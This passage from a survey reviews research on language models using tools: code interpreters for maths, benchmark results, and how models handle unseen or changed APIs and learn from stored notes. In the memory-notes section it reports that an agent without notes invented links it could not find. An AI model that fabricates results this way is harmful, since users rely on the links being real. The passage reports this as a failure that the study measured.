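The oracle example also differs greatly from mathematics, because the answer to a maths problem follows from the question, while no amount of reasoning can reveal a random string. The proof fits lookup tools better, since a model can't deduce today's weather or the contents of a file. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, where it is arguably stronger than in their main case.

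### Gains by type of problem

Lin and Xu's experiments are better evidence about mathematics than their theorems are. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. They tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 very hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

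| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, any of 256 | With Python, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts, the difference on AIME comes down to two problems in one year and three in the other. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The Omni-MATH result is stronger, with 15.4% of the problems solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The gap in the first proof would allow for that 1.8%, although chance could also explain some of it.

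The text-only model in this comparison seems to be the original Qwen3-8B, without reinforcement learning. If so, the gain combines the effects of Python and of that training. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training, with and without code. Given many attempts, the untrained model with a prompt that offered code solved the most problems. Code therefore extended what the model could solve even without training.

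Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits a standard algorithm, from 1 to 5. As expected, the gain was largest on the problems rated highest. But even on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the tool-using model led by about nine points over 256 attempts.

Their examples suggest why. One problem is to find the pairs of numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. The model derived an equation by reasoning, then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs and found 940 that work. In another problem, it used code to test a guess on special cases before it wrote a proof. Testing a guess this way helps even when no algorithm solves the problem.

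Bai and colleagues sorted problems by subject instead. Code helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only marginally in geometry, even after training. They argue that success in geometry depends on setting up the figure correctly, and accurate calculation doesn't help if the figure is wrong. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lin and Xu's, because a geometry problem can suit an algorithm well once someone has put it into coordinates.

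Code also shortens the written reasoning. Bai and colleagues' trained model averaged 1,726 tokens per answer, while a model of similar size that reasoned at length in text averaged 13,831. But the model using code solved only 34.4% of problems, compared with 44.7% for the other model. For small models in 2025, long reasoning could raise accuracy more than a code interpreter.

### What effective code use looks like

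A program that runs without an error can still be wrong. In Bai and colleagues' tests on AIME problems, 36.0% of wrong responses contained only code that ran successfully, and 39.4% of correct responses contained at least one program that failed. An error message gives the model a reason to revise its work, but the model may stop too early if the program returns a plausible number.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared three models on puzzles and maths problems to find habits that distinguish models that use code well. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, checked intermediate results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target in at least 96% of its responses. It revised a failed approach in 44% of them, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. Three models are too few to show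 that these habits cause better results.

The researchers therefore tested the habits in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the training examples to include them, then put the models through the same reinforcement learning as in the ReTool project. The table shows average scores on two AIME years and another maths test.

| Model | Ordinary examples | Examples with the habits |
|---|---|---|
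| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

Teaching these habits helped the weaker models but hurt the strongest, Qwen3-8B. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the new examples disrupted what Qwen3-8B had already learned, and the same examples helped an earlier version of the model that had not had that training. This is some evidence that developers can teach good habits, but teaching them to a model that already has them can make it worse.

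They also tried adding a word such as "let" or "wait" when a model was about to stop reasoning, to make it continue. Adding "let" twice raised Qwen3-8B's maths score from 28.9% to 30.1%, while adding "wait" slightly lowered it. Both words lowered the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B.

### Leading models in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful test of what tools add for stronger models. Its 2,500 expert questions from many fields were chosen so that a quick web search can't answer them. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model scored 8.3% at launch and that the record had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

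The online digest *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the exam without tools and 64.7% with them, a net reduction in errors of a little under a fifth. The tools included web search and code execution, so the result doesn't show which one helped. With tools, the model could also continue for up to three million tokens by compressing its context, which may account for part of the gain. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site.

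Later models with tools score about the same. The software company Vellum lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing scores from different testers doesn't show the effect of tools. For example, Fable 5 scored 53% in a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but it also refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

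GPT-6 Astra does much better in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and Vellum lists 87.8% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. These single scores are close to the maximum, but they don't show how much code contributed.

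Models without tools have caught up with models that use them on school word problems. A calculator greatly improved Toolformer's scores in 2023, but it lowered the scores of two newer models in the 2026 test with distracting sentences.

Code still helps a great deal when the task involves files. thezvi reports that, on a set of 100 requests about real PDF documents, Claude Fable 5 fully met the requirements 29.8% of the time. The score rose to 72.7% with Anthropic's surrounding software and to 87.6% with Python tools. Python also helped every model considerably on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design.

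## Generalisation to new tools and tasks

Most of the gains in accuracy and reasoning described so far came from a search engine or a Python interpreter, and developers have trained models on both for years. A user may connect a model to thousands of other tools, some of them newer than the model. Researchers who write that tool use "generalises" can mean any of three things:

- A model trained on some tools can use others.
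- A model can cope when a tool it knows changes.
- Training with tools helps a model with new kinds of task, perhaps even when it has no tools.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A model that can call any weather service from its description may still use an old argument name after the service changes it.

### ToolLLM's tests on unseen tools

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran a large early test of whether a model can use tools it did not see in training. They collected 53,190 APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI and kept 16,464 after removing broken and unreliable ones. These belong to 3,451 tools in 49 categories, such as sports, finance and weather.

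ChatGPT read the documentation of a few APIs at a time and wrote almost 200,000 requests that would need them. It then tried to fulfil the requests with real API calls, using DFSDT, a search method that can backtrack. The researchers kept the records of 126,486 successful attempts and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on them to make ToolLLaMA.

ToolLLM tested its model, ToolLLaMA, on new requests for familiar tools, on new tools from familiar categories, and on tools from entirely new categories. Every model received the documentation for the right APIs and used DFSDT. The table shows pass rates as judged by ChatGPT.

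| Request needs | What is new | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | Request only | 57.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| One tool | Tool | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| One tool | Category | 62.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| Several tools from a category | Request only | 77.0 | 75.0 | 79.5 |
| Several tools from a category | Category | 77.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 |
| Several tools from a themed collection | Request only | 66.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

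ToolLLaMA's scores didn't fall on new tools, but the tests may differ in difficulty. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no fine-tuning on ToolBench, so their scores roughly indicate how hard each test was. On single-tool requests, both scored lowest on the tools ToolLLaMA had seen in training. ToolLLaMA trailed GPT-4 by 3 points on those tools, by 10.5 on new tools and by 5 on new categories, so unfamiliar tools may have lowered its score by a few points. Nearly all the scores are whole or half points, which suggests about 200 requests per test and a margin of error of about 7 points. The tests were therefore too small to detect a modest drop.

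Two other versions of LLaMA, fine-tuned only for conversation, completed none of the requests, so the tool training mattered. Without backtracking, ToolLLaMA's average completion rate fell from 66.7% to 29.0%.

The unseen tools came from the same marketplace as the training tools, with documentation in the same format and requests written by the same model. APIBench, a dataset from the Gorilla project, is less similar to ToolLLaMA's training data because its calls load machine-learning models from online hubs. Given the right documentation, ToolLLaMA wrote 86% to 89% of these calls correctly, while the Gorilla model, which was trained on APIBench, scored 89% to 94%. When retrievers chose the documentation, ToolLLaMA scored 17% to 51% and Gorilla 16% to 50%. Having the right documentation made far more difference than training on the tools.

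### Training on simulated tools

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) built its training data without running any real tools. ChatGPT expanded short descriptions from a public list of APIs into full documentation, and language models then simulated the user, the assistant and the tool. This produced 3,938 examples covering 426 tools, which the researchers used to fine-tune Vicuna, a conversational version of LLaMA. They tested the fine-tuned model on 10 simulated tools and 11 real APIs that were not in the training data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

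| Model | New simulated tools | Real APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| The same model after ToolAlpaca training | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 72.8% |

The trained model's score fell 8.6 points when it moved from simulated to real tools, while GPT-3.5's fell 2.2. This may mean that the simulation leaves out something about real services, but the two tests had only 100 and 114 requests, so the difference could also be due to chance.

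A more useful result for developers is that, with the number of training examples held constant, the model scored 51 after training on 10 different tools and 70 after training on 400.

### Reading documentation or remembering it

In *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote about ten requests for each of 1,645 APIs, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. They divided the pairs of requests and APIs into training and test sets, so most of the APIs in the test probably also appeared in training. The main results therefore don't show that Gorilla can use unseen tools, but they do show how two ways of training lead to different habits. One version of Gorilla trained on requests alone, and the other also saw the right documentation with each request. These are their scores on APIs from the model hub HuggingFace:

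| Training | No documentation in the test | Documentation found by BM25 | Right documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | 71.7% | 11.3% | 45.6% |
| Requests and documentation | 0% | 17.0% | 91.3% |

The version trained on requests alone had memorised the APIs, and even the right documentation lowered its score. The version trained with documentation had learned to take the call from the documentation and couldn't write one without it. The paper's prose contradicts its table, claiming that the right documentation slightly helped the version trained on requests alone. Qin, Liang and colleagues later measured 44.4% for the same combination, which supports the table.

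Qu and colleagues conclude that tuning ties a model to the tools in its training data. This is true of models that memorise tools, such as the Gorilla version trained on requests alone, but it is too broad for ToolLLaMA and ToolAlpaca, because they were trained to follow whatever documentation they received.

### Unfamiliar tools and newer models

Like ToolLLaMA, current commercial models follow the schemas in the prompt, but familiar tools still have some advantage, as Anthropic reports for Claude. Outsiders can't easily measure this advantage because companies don't publish which tools their models trained on.

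*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a November study of agent memory, includes a baseline that shows where a recent model has trouble with a large collection of tools. GPT-5.5 received indirectly worded requests that typically needed three to ten or more tools from a pool of hundreds. It couldn't see the tools at first and had to find them with a BM25 search. On average, it

- found 75.2% of the tools it needed,
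- called 68.0% of them, and
- made 66.0% of the necessary calls correctly.

Of the 34 points lost, about 25 came from failing to find a tool, 7 from not calling a tool the agent had found, and 2 from wrong arguments. Only half of the agent's relevant calls were correct, but wrong arguments lost few points partly because it could retry rejected calls.

The software replayed stored responses and gave the same generic error for every wrong call, so the test doesn't show how agents cope with the varied failures of live servers. OpenAI's test of tool search also leaves open how well agents generalise to unfamiliar tools, because it didn't compare unfamiliar tools with familiar ones.

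Reinforcement learning might help with unfamiliar tools, since it lets a model practise exploring and recovering from errors. But Search-R1, ReTool and SimpleTIR each trained and tested models with the same kind of tool, either a search engine or a code interpreter, so their gains are not evidence about new tools. A 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues still lists generalisation across many tools as an open problem.

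### When a known tool changes

Patil, Zhang and colleagues report that Gorilla adapts when documentation changes. In their examples, the documentation names a larger version of an image model or a different place to download it from, and Gorilla changes its call to match. They don't measure how often this works.

Adapting is harder when the documentation is out of date. In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 change the names, arguments and output formats of a set of tools. The prompt still described the original tools. When a model called a tool that no longer existed, the error message recommended its replacement.

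Their method, ToolEVO, lets a model practise with changed tools. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of calls for one question and spends more attempts on the promising ones. At each point $s$ in a sequence, the search picks the call $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward after that call (1 for a solved question, −1 for a failure) and $P$ is the model's probability of making the call. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to this point, $N(s,a)$ is the number of attempts at this call, and $c$ is a constant.

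Suppose the search has tried one call eight times, with an average reward of 0.5, and a second call once, with a reward of 0. If $c$ is 1 and both calls have a probability of 0.5, their values are 0.67 and 0.75, so the search tries the second call next.

After a rejected call, the model identifies the error and tries again. Once it has used a replacement successfully, it adds the new instructions to its prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on successful trajectories from this practice and, for comparison, another on successful trajectories with the original tools. The table shows accuracy on the easier questions.

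| Model | Original tools | Changes ToolEVO practised on | New changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no tool training | 35.5% | 31.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the original tools | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with ToolEVO | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 63.5% | 60.2% |

Training on the original tools doubled Llama's score, but most of that advantage disappeared when the tools changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to rely too heavily on the descriptions in its prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama without this training also lost about 70% of its score with the new changes.

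The larger commercial models did much better on these questions. But on harder ones, GPT-4o's score fell from 36.2% to 24.4% with the new changes, while the ToolEVO model's fell only from 30.3% to 28.3%. Both commercial models date from 2024, and newer ones may recover better.

Changes to arguments hurt performance more than changes to names, and changes to output formats hurt it least. ToolEVO scored 61.6% on the new changes, 55.4% without the step that rewrites the prompt, and 41.7% without the step in which the model reflects on failed calls.

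An application that uses MCP can request a current list of tools, so its descriptions are less likely to be out of date than those in the experiment. But a real service may not name the replacement for a tool it has removed, which would make the task harder than in the experiment.

### Learning tools in sequence

Training new tools into a model's weights may damage what the model learned about earlier ones. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, tested this with OPT models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to do tasks one after another, either by answering directly or by writing a call such as `ADD(23, 35)`. The three sets of tasks were basic arithmetic, harder arithmetic with ambiguous wording, and language tasks in which the tool was another language model.

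The researchers measured forgetting as the average share of its best earlier score that a model had lost on each old task. In simplified notation, after $n$ tasks it is

$$f=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\max\left(\frac{p_k^{\text{best}}-p_k^{\text{now}}}{p_k^{\text{best}}},\;0\right)$$

A fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25% forgetting, and a fall from 30% to 27% counts as 10%, so the measure can favour a model that never learned much.

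Models that used tools learned each new task better than models that answered directly, and the smallest tool-using models often beat the largest models without tools. But tool-using models also forgot more, losing over 80%, 30% and 85% on the three sets of tasks. Larger models forgot about as much as smaller ones. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that tool-using models forget more because each tool needs its own kind of call, while direct answers look similar from task to task, since most are numbers or common words.

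Replay, which mixes some examples from earlier tasks into later training, largely solved the problem. It cut forgetting in the tool-using models by at least 70%, to less than a tenth of the level in models without tools. The models are old and the tools very simple, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems. Forgetting also matters less when a tool's schema is in the prompt, because the model doesn't need to have learned it.

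### Notes from earlier successes and failures

An agent can also store what it learns as text instead of updating its weights. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* tested this with the GPT-5.5 agent described above on four sequences of 200 tasks. After every 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 reviewed the agent's trajectories, without seeing the correct answers, and wrote notes for later tasks. Some notes described behaviour worth repeating, and others described mistakes and how to avoid them. The agent could keep at most ten notes of each kind, so GPT-5.5 had to merge, revise or drop older ones.

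| Notes in the prompt | Needed tools found | Needed calls made correctly | Share of calls that were correct | Turns | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Notes from failures mainly helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while notes from successes reduced wasted calls. In one task, a user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources and an example of a word in use. Without notes, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary tool and invented the links. With both kinds of notes, it searched separately for each part and found a tool for each.

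Any kind of note led to significantly more correct answers than no notes, but the differences between the three kinds were not significant. The study is therefore better evidence for keeping notes than for combining the two kinds. Each list of notes can also add about 5,000 tokens to the prompt.

The study then swapped notes between two simulated users, one who mostly worked with email and news and one who mostly wanted games and music. Without notes, the agent answered 72.0% of their tasks correctly. The other user's notes raised this to 75.0%, and the user's own notes raised it to 78.0%. When the agent could keep updating the other user's notes, it reached 78.5%. The borrowed notes hardly changed the share of needed tools the agent found (79.3% against 79.0%), so advice that helps an agent find tools may be specific to a field.

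The method also worked with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, raising its success rate on tasks such as file management and travel booking from 45.0% to 69.8%. The best earlier memory method reached 68.5%, and with 50 tasks in each of four fields, this difference is too small to show which method is better.

### New kinds of task

The evidence that tool training transfers to new tasks comes mainly from models that work with images. *SpaceTools* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer spatial questions with tools that point to places in an image. The model scored 72.3% on the kind of task it had trained on and 34.3% on RefSpatial, a task it had not seen. Models fine-tuned without tools scored zero on RefSpatial, possibly in part because their answers were in an unusable form. The tools also improved the original model's RefSpatial results without any fine-tuning, so the training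 can't account for the whole 34.3%.

*OpenVisTool* (2026) better controls for the effect of the training questions. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of Qwen3.5-9B on tool-use trajectories from five fields, and another on the same questions solved without tools. The models trained with tools did better, and their training also improved results on two benchmarks from other fields. This suggests that a model can learn a general habit of looking for visual evidence.

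### What remains without the tools

Training a model with tools often raises its score even when it is tested without them. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated the training of DeepEyes, a model that learns to zoom in on parts of an image. During training, the model's accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on one test and from 69.3% to 73.5% on another. The trained model called the tool often but gained little from it. The researchers suspect that many of the training questions didn't require zooming.

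These figures alone don't show that the tool caused the improvement, because the model was also practising the questions. Ma and colleagues found that models trained without a similar crop tool were about as accurate, when tested without tools, as models trained with it, so the gain seems to come mostly from practice.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a small benefit from early tool use. Its agent used tools in about 20% of cases early in training and later stopped. An otherwise identical agent trained without tools finished with an accuracy of 58.1%, about 1% lower. The researchers describe the early calls as scaffolding, but a gap that small could easily come from chance.

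In text models, the effect of tool training on performance without tools depends on what the training teaches. Toolformer became better at arithmetic even with its calculator disabled, while the models that learned to search during pretraining answered fewer factual questions without search. Training on call formats alone can also reduce performance. Roth and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 11,241 synthetic examples covering 30 tools, then tested them without tools. The 7-billion-parameter model became significantly worse at the school maths problems in GSM8K, with a smaller effect on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't change on either test. Roth and colleagues think memorising tools weakens a model's ability to learn from its prompt, but the loss could also be ordinary forgetting, since the new examples contained no maths practice.
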